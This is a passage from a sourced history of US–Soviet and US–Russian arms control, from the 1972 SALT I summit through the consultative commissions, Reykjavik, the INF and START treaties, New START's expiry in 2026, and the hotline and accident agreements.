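In April Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow, where Brezhnev accepted a ceiling on submarines and a five-year freeze. These were gains, since the Soviets had at first offered a freeze of only eighteen months. But the Soviet ceiling was much higher than the American one. Rogers thought the inequality would look bad, and Smith thought the United States might be better off with no submarine limit. By Smith's account, Nixon said "Bullshit" when Smith proposed wording that would leave room to improve the offer.

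The final limits on submarine missiles were as follows:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers allowed without scrapping older ones (the baseline) | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum number of launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum number of modern submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country had to scrap one older launcher for every new one it added above the baseline. A higher Soviet baseline would therefore let Moscow add more new launchers without scrapping old ones. Kissinger and Brezhnev had discussed the baseline in April but had not agreed on a number.

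The Soviets claimed 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, or 768 launchers. In a message to Smith the day before the summit, Kissinger put the real number of submarines at 41 to 43. According to a cable published by the Office of the Historian, the delegation in Helsinki had worked out a different figure, 740 launchers. It subtracted the 209 old land-based launchers that the Soviets could scrap from the ceiling of 950, which left 741, and rounded down. The Soviet Union would then have to scrap practically all of those old launchers to reach its ceiling.

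It was also unclear whether the baseline included the missiles on older submarines. The Soviet navy had about 30 of these missiles on nuclear-powered submarines that the Americans called H-class, and about 60 on diesel submarines they called G-class.

### The Moscow summit

Nixon arrived in Moscow on 22 May, two weeks after ordering the mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main harbour. Kissinger had expected the Soviets, North Vietnam's allies, to cancel the summit. They went ahead with it, as Xi would after the chip rule of November 2026. Officials had other agreements ready, including one on incidents at sea, but several decisions on SALT remained.

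Smith and his delegation stayed in Helsinki. Nixon did not want Smith to get much credit for the agreements. Kissinger admitted in his memoirs that he had not suggested bringing the delegations to Moscow, partly out of vanity and a wish to control the final talks, and he later thought it would have been better to bring them. Nixon also refused to use a State Department interpreter, because the department would then have received a record of what he said.

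On 25 May Kissinger met Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers who knew the weapons well. The American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, shows that they disagreed about what they had already agreed to. Smirnov said that in March Nixon had accepted the figure of 48 modern submarines. Kissinger answered that his 48 had always included older boats, and Dobrynin told him, "Not with me." Each man was relying on his own government's account of a private conversation.

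Kissinger then noticed that the Soviet draft referred to 740 missiles on "nuclear" submarines, which he said would strictly include the H-class. Smirnov agreed and said this had always been the Soviet position, although he had said earlier in the session that the figure covered only modern submarines. In Kissinger's memoirs, Smirnov concedes the point by accident after asking what "H-class" means. The record suggests that Smirnov was changing his position, and Kissinger deserves more credit than he gave himself in the memoirs. With the H-class counted, the Soviets would have to give up about 240 old launchers instead of 210 to have 950 modern ones.

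The treatment of the G-class submarines was still unsettled. Kissinger proposed leaving their missiles out of the count unless the Soviets replaced them with modern ones, and telephoned Smith for his opinion. Smith (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, replied that he was not "sufficiently clued in" to the Moscow talks to give firm advice. He set out conditions on which the United States could accept something similar, then had second thoughts and sent another message warning against "a free ride for the Soviets".

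Kissinger answered angrily that the G-class missiles had a range of only 300 to 700 miles, that the boats had to surface to fire them, and that they made up less than 3 percent of the Soviet force. He later attributed Smith's change of mind to frustration at being so far from the end of his own negotiation. Smith writes in his memoir, *Doubletalk*, that he simply reread his first message and began to doubt it. Kissinger had the better argument about the missiles, but he was asking his chief negotiator to judge a formula late at night without showing him the conversations that had produced it.

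Nixon and Kissinger made another mistake on 23 May, when they proposed that neither country should increase the size of its missiles by more than 15 percent. Smith's military adviser saw immediately that this would stop the Minuteman III, America's own new missile with several warheads, and Smith warned Kissinger. The Soviets withdrew from that discussion after a Politburo meeting. Kissinger then insisted on a 15 percent limit on increases in silo dimensions, and the Soviets agreed. He did not realise that this would allow a 32 percent increase in volume (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32), enough for a large new Soviet missile, the SS-19.

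Brezhnev and Nixon also agreed that each country's two ABM sites must be at least 1,500 kilometres apart, not knowing that their delegations had already settled on 1,300. Kissinger concluded in his memoirs that "heads of government should not negotiate complex subjects."

The Soviets accepted the last American terms on the morning of 26 May and insisted on signing that evening. The delegations finished the texts, which contained errors, on their way to Moscow, so the two leaders had to sign corrected versions privately the next day.

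Smith and Kissinger disagree about the effect of the deadline. Smith thought it put more pressure on the visitor than on the host, particularly a visitor facing an election in six months. Kissinger wrote that he had been prepared to let the date slip and had used Brezhnev's own deadline against him. The record supports Kissinger on this point. Late on 25 May he told Gromyko there would be no signing the next day, and the Soviets then gave way.

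Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) is harsher on both Americans, finding that Nixon had an uncertain grasp of the issues and that Kissinger kept him from advisers who could have helped. The State Department's historians thought the confusion in Moscow had not fundamentally changed the agreements. It did more political than military damage. Senator Henry Jackson and other critics attacked the high Soviet submarine numbers, and Congress approved the Interim Agreement with an amendment calling for future limits to be equal.

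### The Standing Consultative Commission

Both delegations expected questions to arise after the leaders signed, so in their first session, in 1969, they discussed a permanent body to deal with them. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created that body, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The SCC was to consider questions about compliance and ambiguous situations, receive information that either side volunteered, and agree on procedures for destroying weapons. It could also discuss changes in the strategic situation and propose amendments. It could not punish either government or give it orders.

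The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972), which founded the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), is less than a page long. The two governments signed it on 21 December 1972, seven months after the summit. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it needed. The SCC had to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. A working group from the SALT delegations drafted both the memorandum and the SCC's rules, so people who had negotiated the agreements also designed the body that would interpret them.

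Under the *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* (Federation of American Scientists), the commissioners took turns presiding and could bring in experts, set up working groups and write to each other between sessions. They had to keep the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them.

The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) lists the commission's members and session dates. Sidney Graybeal, who had co-chaired the working group, was the American commissioner, with an air force general as his deputy. The Soviets appointed General G. I. Ustinov as commissioner and a diplomat, Viktor Karpov, as his deputy. The SCC held eight sessions between May 1973 and May 1976, each lasting from about two to eleven weeks. The commissioners worked from instructions approved by their governments. American officials believed that privacy made the discussions franker.

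The SCC spent its first three sessions mainly on rules for replacing and dismantling launchers and for notifying the other side. The Interim Agreement let each side trade old launchers for new ones, but it did not define exactly when an old launcher ceased to exist. If a crew removed a missile but left its silo intact, for example, another crew could put a missile back. The SCC finished two protocols in June 1974, in time for the two sides to sign them on 3 July at Nixon and Brezhnev's summit in Moscow.

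The rules were soon useful. In early 1976 the Soviet Union launched new submarines faster than it dismantled the land-based launchers they were replacing. Its representatives admitted in the SCC that the dismantling of 41 launchers was overdue. They promised to finish by June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials before then. The Soviet Union kept both promises. It had broken the rules, but because both sides knew exactly what the rules required, they could agree on a remedy without involving their leaders.

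Article VI of the ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", so that neither side could secretly turn defences against aircraft into defences against missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw a Soviet air-defence radar operating during missile tests. The Soviets might have been testing whether it could track warheads, or they might only have been using it to monitor the test range. The Americans raised the matter in the SCC, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

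The SCC then spent several years defining the phrase. Under the resulting understanding, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission*, a radar has not been tested in an ABM mode merely because a missile crossed its field of view. The radar must have been doing its normal job, and must not have been performing a function that only an ABM radar performs or working with an ABM radar. The two sides were to bring any future doubts about a particular radar back to the SCC.

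### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could also help guide interceptors over a wide area. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed.

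The Americans raised the issue of the radar in the SCC, without success. The photographs clearly showed its location and direction, so a more precise definition would not have helped. The Soviet commissioner could not accept the American view until his government was willing to admit a violation and abandon an expensive installation, which took six years.

Presidents and foreign ministers took up the matter instead. The United States instructed its delegation to the treaty's third five-year review, held in 1988, to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar, according to a directive in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it, and told the Soviet parliament the following month that it had violated the treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power,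 and better relations with Washington mattered more to him than the radar.

Privacy worked less well for Krasnoyarsk than for the late launchers. It had helped Soviet officials admit a delay, but it also kept the American public from seeing what the SCC was achieving. Critics of SALT had long doubted whether the United States could verify it, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reports that some observers considered verifiability the most important test of any new agreement. Years of secret SCC meetings could not reassure these critics while the Soviets went on building.

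New technology caused a different difficulty. A statement attached to the treaty required the two sides to use the SCC to discuss any ABM systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. This was a sensible way to deal with weapons that nobody could yet describe, but in 1985 President Ronald Reagan's administration claimed that the treaty allowed more development and testing of such systems than earlier administrations had believed. Reagan hoped to build a missile defence partly in space, and the SCC could not decide for him whether the treaty permitted it.

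### Vladivostok and SALT II

The leaders continued to meet while the SCC worked. At their Moscow summit in July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol to the ABM Treaty that cut the number of missile defense sites each country was allowed from two to one. The Americans kept their site at a missile field, and the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. Both countries gave up little, because neither had built a second site.

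Nixon resigned a month later. In November his successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok, and they agreed on the outline of a new treaty to last until the end of 1985. Each side could have up to 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers in total, and up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry several warheads each, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The equal totals addressed the main complaint in Congress about the Interim Agreement. Brezhnev also dropped a demand to count American weapons based in Europe.

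Ford and Kissinger thought the difficult part was over, but early in 1975 the delegations discovered that they disagreed about which weapons the totals covered. The Americans wanted to count a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, and the Soviets wanted to count American cruise missiles. The negotiators took more than four years to finish the treaty, by which time the United States had a different president. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before the treaty was finished, and both governments said they would continue to observe it.

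Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty. The Senate never voted on it, but both governments still kept to most of the limits until 1986, when Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, announced that the United States would no longer observe them. Each side had probably stayed within the limits because it could see by satellite that the other was doing so, and because without them both would have had to plan for a larger enemy force.

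The outline that Ford and Brezhnev agreed on at Vladivostok in 1974 survived the change to Carter, and the treaty signed at Vienna restrained both arsenals for seven years even though it was never ratified. But Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on totals without agreeing on which weapons to count, and Carter could not win the Senate's consent to the treaty. Six summits in seven years did not prevent relations from collapsing after the invasion of Afghanistan.

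### The end of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty lasted longest. At its first five-year review, the two governments found that it had worked well and needed no amendment. The SCC continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part alongside Russia from 1993. By then the most difficult question was how to distinguish defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty restricted, from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not.

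Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin issued joint statements on the question in 1994 and 1995 and discussed it again in 1996. In March 1997 they had to instruct their negotiators to finish (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The SCC completed the agreements at its 55th session that August (*ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997). Many Republican senators opposed the ABM Treaty itself, and Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate, so they did not take effect.

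President George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. Article XV allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. The United States left on 13 June 2002, and builders broke ground on a missile-defence site in Alaska a few days later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not feel threatened.

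## From the INF Treaty to New START, 1985 to 2026

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing for the first time to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. They signed START I, which cut long-range weapons, in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. Each treaty had a standing commission, as SALT I had. None of the three is still in force. START I expired on schedule in 2009, the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

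### From Geneva to Reykjavik

The Soviet Union broke off arms talks in November 1983, when the United States began to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe. According to Sokov's history of START I for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the two countries' foreign ministers restarted the talks in January 1985 to cover long-range weapons, intermediate-range missiles and missile defence.

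President Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held their first summit in Geneva that November. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and endorsed the idea of halving their arsenals. Their negotiators then made little progress for ten months. In September 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan to propose "a quick one-on-one meeting, let us say in Iceland or in London". *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) includes the letter and many other American and Soviet documents.

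American officials thought the meeting in Reykjavik would only prepare for a later summit. According to their briefing book, the best they could hope for was a compromise on missile warheads between an American figure of 5,500 and a Soviet one of 6,400. On the morning of 11 October, Gorbachev instead proposed to halve all long-range weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both sides would keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and test space-based defences, including those planned under Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), only in laboratories. That afternoon Reagan suggested that experts meet at eight in the evening and report by morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit.

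### The all-night session

Paul Nitze, who had served on the SALT I delegation, led the American experts. The Soviets surprised them by sending Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. The Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik* points out that the American team had no senior officer and that Nitze had much less authority to make a deal. The Soviet team also included Viktor Karpov, a former deputy commissioner on the SALT commission.

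The Soviet record, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), shows that Akhromeyev and Nitze spent much of the night arguing over what a 50 percent cut meant. Akhromeyev wanted each country to halve each type of weapon. The United States had about 1,020 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union 1,398, so halving them would have left 510 and 699. Nitze refused to accept unequal totals and wanted both sides to come down to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with lower limits within those totals for particular types. Akhromeyev objected that the limits on particular types would force the Soviet Union, which relied mainly on land-based missiles, to rebuild its forces.

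After several hours they were stuck, and both teams went to consult their superiors. The State Department's *Chapter 3, October 1986–December 1987* lists notes that Charles Hill, an aide to Secretary of State George Shultz, took of a conversation at 2 a.m. Akhromeyev came back with permission to accept equal totals. Nitze eventually left the inner limits for later negotiators. They now had a text that limited each side to about 1,600 missiles and bombers and no more than 6,000 warheads.

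They also had to decide how to count a bomber. A large bomber can carry many bombs and short-range missiles, but it is slow and has to get past air defences, so Nitze did not want to count these weapons at all. Akhromeyev offered to count the bomber as one launcher with one warhead, however many weapons it carried. This favoured the United States, which had far more bombers. Nitze accepted, as long as the rule was clear in the eventual treaty.

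Sea-launched cruise missiles were harder because American ships carried both nuclear and conventional ones. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that nobody could tell their launchers apart. The experts argued over whether to write that the two countries "will find" a solution or "will strive to find" one. They agreed to write that the countries would find a mutually acceptable solution, although they did not know what it would be.

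Verification caused surprisingly little argument. Nitze proposed that the two sides exchange full data on their intermediate-range missiles before and after the cuts, watch each other destroy the missiles, and inspect the remaining missiles and sites. Akhromeyev had no objection and suggested using similar measures for long-range weapons. Moscow had refused foreign inspectors throughout SALT and had accepted them for military exercises in Europe only a month before Reykjavik.

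The experts failed to agree on missiles in Soviet Asia, nuclear tests or missile defence. On missile defence, Karpov reminded Nitze that the SALT commission had worked out what "tested in an ABM mode" meant, and proposed defining the limits on space weapons the same way. Max Kampelman, another American negotiator, answered that his government would not give up activities it considered legal. Both governments had accepted the purpose of the earlier rule, but in Reykjavik they disagreed about whether the United States should be free to develop a space defence at all.

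Savranskaya and Blanton criticize the session because Nitze's team practically ignored Gorbachev's new proposals and, in their view, the experts failed to build on what the leaders had said that day. Their criticism is fair for the first few hours. But by morning the experts had agreed on totals and a rule for bombers that both governments later put into a treaty, and had correctly identified the questions that only the leaders could answer.

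### The breakdown over missile defence

On Sunday morning Reagan told Gorbachev that the arms control group had mostly disappointed him, except on long-range weapons, according to an American record published by the National Security Archive. The leaders then settled the question of Asia themselves, agreeing that the Soviet Union would keep 100 intermediate-range warheads there and the United States would keep 100 on its own territory.

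In the afternoon Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles, and then all nuclear weapons, within ten years. They had almost agreed on how long to stay in the ABM Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reported that Moscow had earlier asked for fifteen years and Washington had offered five, so ten was an easy compromise. But Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to laboratories, and Reagan refused. He wrote in his diary that "the price was high but I wouldn't sell", as quoted in Klein's account for History.com.

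Gorbachev soon moved towards the American position. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton explain that by then it was too late. The Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and the American military chiefs warned that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. In Putnam's terms, Reagan had probably gone outside his win-set.

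### How Reykjavik's results reappeared

After Reykjavik, Washington included the totals of 1,600 and 6,000 in its instructions to its Geneva delegation, according to a document from the Reagan Library. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on SDI. In July he agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well, which made the treaty easier to verify because inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones.

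Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Two days later they discussed regional conflicts while Nitze and Akhromeyev, meeting separately, worked on a joint statement about long-range weapons. The statement, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, repeated the Reykjavik totals and added limits on the largest Soviet missiles. On missile defence, it allowed any testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" without saying what the treaty permitted, so each side could keep its own interpretation and continue negotiating. The Soviets dropped their demand for a deal on missile defence in September 1989, when they also conceded on the Krasnoyarsk radar.

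The leaders had hoped to sign START at their Moscow summit in 1988, but the text was not ready. They brought the INF Treaty into force and approved smaller projects, including a Joint Verification Experiment in which each country's scientists would measure the other's nuclear explosions. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. Its limits, set out in the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, are based in large part on the overnight talks in Reykjavik.

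| | Experts at Reykjavik, 1986 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers, each side | About 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Warheads, each side | No more than 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | No agreement; Nitze had proposed 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Heavy Soviet missiles | A "significant" cut | 154 missiles with 1,540 warheads |
| Bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles | One launcher, one warhead | One launcher, one warhead |
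| Nuclear cruise missiles at sea | A solution "will be found" | Yearly declarations outside the treaty |

The two governments filled the gaps slowly. According to NTI, they did not set the figure of 4,900 until the Washington summit, and they needed six months of intense negotiation in 1990 to decide how to count bombers carrying cruise missiles.

Some of the ideas were older than Reykjavik. Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, had discussed counting rules informally with Soviet officials at Dagomys, a resort on the Black Sea. In an oral history, Rowny says that Akhromeyev then proposed the same rules in Reykjavik. The Soviet record only partly supports him. Akhromeyev did propose counting a bomber carrying bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, but Rowny remembers suggesting that rule for cruise missiles. Nitze, not Akhromeyev, proposed declaring the number of cruise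 missiles at sea, and Akhromeyev turned him down, though START I eventually used declarations.

The Office of the Historian credits the leaders and foreign ministers with moving START forward. It also credits the meetings between Nitze and Akhromeyev and the work of two lesser-known officials who stayed with the talks throughout, Robert Linhard of the National Security Council and James Timbie of the State Department. SALT had relied on secret bargains that the delegations learned about late. At Reykjavik, the experts saw the leaders' proposals within hours and gave them a text the next morning.

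### Inspectors and commissions

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases and updated it every six months. Inspectors checked the lists at the start, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and then made short-notice visits to check that none had reappeared. The treaty allowed each side 20 of these visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a total of 185 over thirteen years.

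Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile. The plant still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. The Americans installed a large X-ray machine to tell the two missiles apart without opening their containers. The two governments quarrelled over its use in early 1990, and their specialists had to work out what it could photograph and how.

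Questions like this went to the Special Verification Commission (SVC), which the INF Treaty created. START I had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). All three, like the SALT commission, met in private and could not overrule either government.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
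| Commission | SVC | JCIC | BCC |
| Required meetings | When either side asked | When either side asked | At least twice a year |
| Routine inspections allowed to each side | 20 a year, falling to 10 and ending in 2001 | Up to 25 a year of the two main kinds | Up to 18 a year |

Under START I, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile as well as the missiles themselves. They arrived at short notice and chose a missile at the base. The crew then opened its nose and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without learning how they were built. Each side also gave the other recordings of the radio signals its missiles sent during test flights. American and former Soviet inspectors made more than a thousand visits in fifteen years.

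Other agreements came to depend on this system. In 2002 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but had no inspections of its own. The Arms Control Association notes that the two countries relied on START I for verification. When START I expired in December 2009, inspections stopped for fourteen months until New START took effect.

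New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By February 2023 the two governments had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, mostly through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are permanent message offices in the two capitals. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) had met 19 times.

One of the longest disputes in New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) was about American weapons that no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. The United States had disabled 56 launch tubes on submarines and converted 41 B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia complained from 2018 that its inspectors could not confirm that these changes were permanent. The BCC never fully resolved the dispute, but kept it from stopping inspections. In February 2021, both governments extended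 the treaty for five years.

### The collapse of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. The United States first raised its suspicions privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a truck, but to less than 500 kilometres. Together the tests let Russia develop a banned weapon, though each could look legal by itself.

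The SVC was poorly placed to deal with this. Inspections had ended in 2001, and the commission, which had to meet only when one side asked, had not met since October 2003. By the time it held its thirtieth session, in November 2016, Russia was about to deploy the missile. Another session in December 2017 made no difference.

Russia first complained that Washington had not said which missile it meant. The Americans had been vague partly to protect their sources. Once they named the missile, Russia said its range was only 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, arguing that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign diplomats and journalists a launcher and a missile container. The Americans stayed away because no one can measure a missile's range by looking at its container.

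The United States announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019 and left on 2 August. Russia's missile was the official reason and probably a sufficient one. But American officials had also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build hundreds of such missiles. Putin had made a similar complaint about Russia's neighbours in 2007. By the end, both the American and Russian governments could see advantages in being free of the treaty.

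### New START's last six years

The two governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They continued to exchange data and notifications, and the BCC met in October 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That August, when Washington tried to restart inspections, Russia closed its bases to US inspectors, saying Western travel sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to reach the United States.

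The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) could have worked on the problems with flights and visas. It was due to meet in Cairo on 29 November 2022 to discuss inspections, but Russia called off the session the day before. Russia's deputy foreign minister cited American support for Ukraine and disagreements over the agenda. In January 2023 the State Department formally found that Russia was violating New START by refusing both inspections and a BCC meeting.

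Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. He said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases and that it was absurd to let Americans inspect those bases. The treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's limits and to continue giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Over the next few months, the United States stopped sending Russia most of its own data and notifications.

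As a result, the Americans became less certain about Russia's forces, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the official American compliance report for 2024, which said Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number.

### Limits and contacts since February 2026

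In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year after New START expired, if the United States did the same. Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me". But *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with "only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. Washington wanted China to take part.

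The two governments may have reached an informal understanding at the same time. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that in talks in Abu Dhabi both sides had recognised the need to "act responsibly" and begin negotiations as soon as possible (Briefly's *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal would have expired in August. On 20 October Peskov was still calling for urgent talks, and Moscow still said that Washington had never answered its offer (VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*).

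Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, both with Xi and separately. The three leaders' declaration takes its sentence about nuclear war from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism. The leaders announced no limits. China still says that the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 warheads each, must make large cuts before it accepts limits on its own arsenal of more than 600.

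No agreement now limits American or Russian long-range weapons, and neither country can inspect the other's. They have also lost the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), which NTI describes as an established channel for dialogue whose absence makes worst-case planning more likely.

### Did the commissions fail?

The record of New START mostly supports the view that its Bilateral Consultative Commission worked until leaders withdrew their support. The commission had handled disagreements for a decade and had scheduled a meeting in Cairo. Russia called off the meeting for reasons that had little to do with warheads and more to do with the war in Ukraine, which the commissioners could not have settled.

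The INF Treaty is a less clear case. The SVC still existed, but neither government used it for thirteen years. According to American officials, Russia began testing the 9M729 during that time. If the commission had met regularly and inspections had continued, the Americans might have raised the issue before Russia had spent years developing the missile. That might not have changed Putin's mind, since he already doubted the treaty's value. But leaving the commission to meet only on request, and letting inspections end after thirteen years, made the problem harder to solve.

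Critics of arms control draw a harsher lesson from the same events: a commission can make a violation look like a technical question and give a government an excuse to delay its response. Washington spent almost six years discussing the missile with Moscow, in the SVC and elsewhere, while Russia moved from testing to deployment. The danger is real when a violation is deliberate. The argument is weaker for issues like late launchers or X-ray machines, where both sides wanted the treaty to work and needed somebody to decide how.

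Commissions may also do less to keep countries within treaty limits than their supporters suggest. Russia seems to have stayed near New START's limits for three years after it stopped attending the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. The United States and the Soviet Union had likewise mostly kept to SALT II, which was never ratified. A government may observe a limit simply to save money.

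The commissions and inspections left both governments with people experienced in arms control. Negotiators finished New START in about a year, compared with nine years for START I, and both delegations included people who had carried out START I inspections. American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's bases in March 2020, so each year fewer experienced inspectors will be available to help with a successor treaty.

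## Hotlines and incident agreements

In 2023 Russia promised to keep warning the United States of its missile launches. That promise rests on a more modest kind of agreement than New START. Such agreements settle only whom to contact about a dangerous event and how fast, and they limit no weapons. Washington and Moscow made four of them between 1963 and 1987 and kept using them through years of very bad relations. Washington and Beijing have made several since 1998, and the AI incident channel of September 2026 would be another. But Chinese officials have often refused to talk when relations were at their worst.

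### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took half a day to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* explains that the link began as a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular belief. The two sides later replaced the teleprinters with fax machines and then computers. Writing is slower than talking, but each leader can use his own language, and the other gets an exact text that his advisers can study before he replies.

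The American end of the hotline is in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Each government promised only to deliver messages promptly to its leader, so the officers on duty do not have to reply for the president. A junior officer can deliver a message at any hour without asking permission.

According to an American statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted to keep the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy. The operators still exchanged test messages every hour, often passages from literature, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. If a test did not arrive, they knew within the hour that something was wrong.

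American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the US Navy sent aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war.

### Warnings about nuclear accidents

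The hotline leaves each leader free to decide what deserves a message, but the Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 requires one in some cases. Two working groups under the SALT delegations prepared the agreement along with an upgrade of the hotline. They had settled the main issues by that summer, well before SALT I was ready.

As PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on nuclear disarmament, summarises the agreement, each government must warn the other immediately if a risk of nuclear war arises from:

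- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon;
- unidentified objects that its early-warning systems detect.

Each side must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory toward the other. The agreement has no end date. The two sides promised to consult on any questions but created no commission and scheduled no reviews.

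The weakness is that the government responsible for the accident decides whether it creates a risk of war, and will usually prefer to think it doesn't. That government has more reason to speak if the other side can see that something is wrong. For example, after an explosion on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda in October 1986, Moscow told Washington within about a day that there was no danger of a nuclear detonation. American forces were already watching the submarine.

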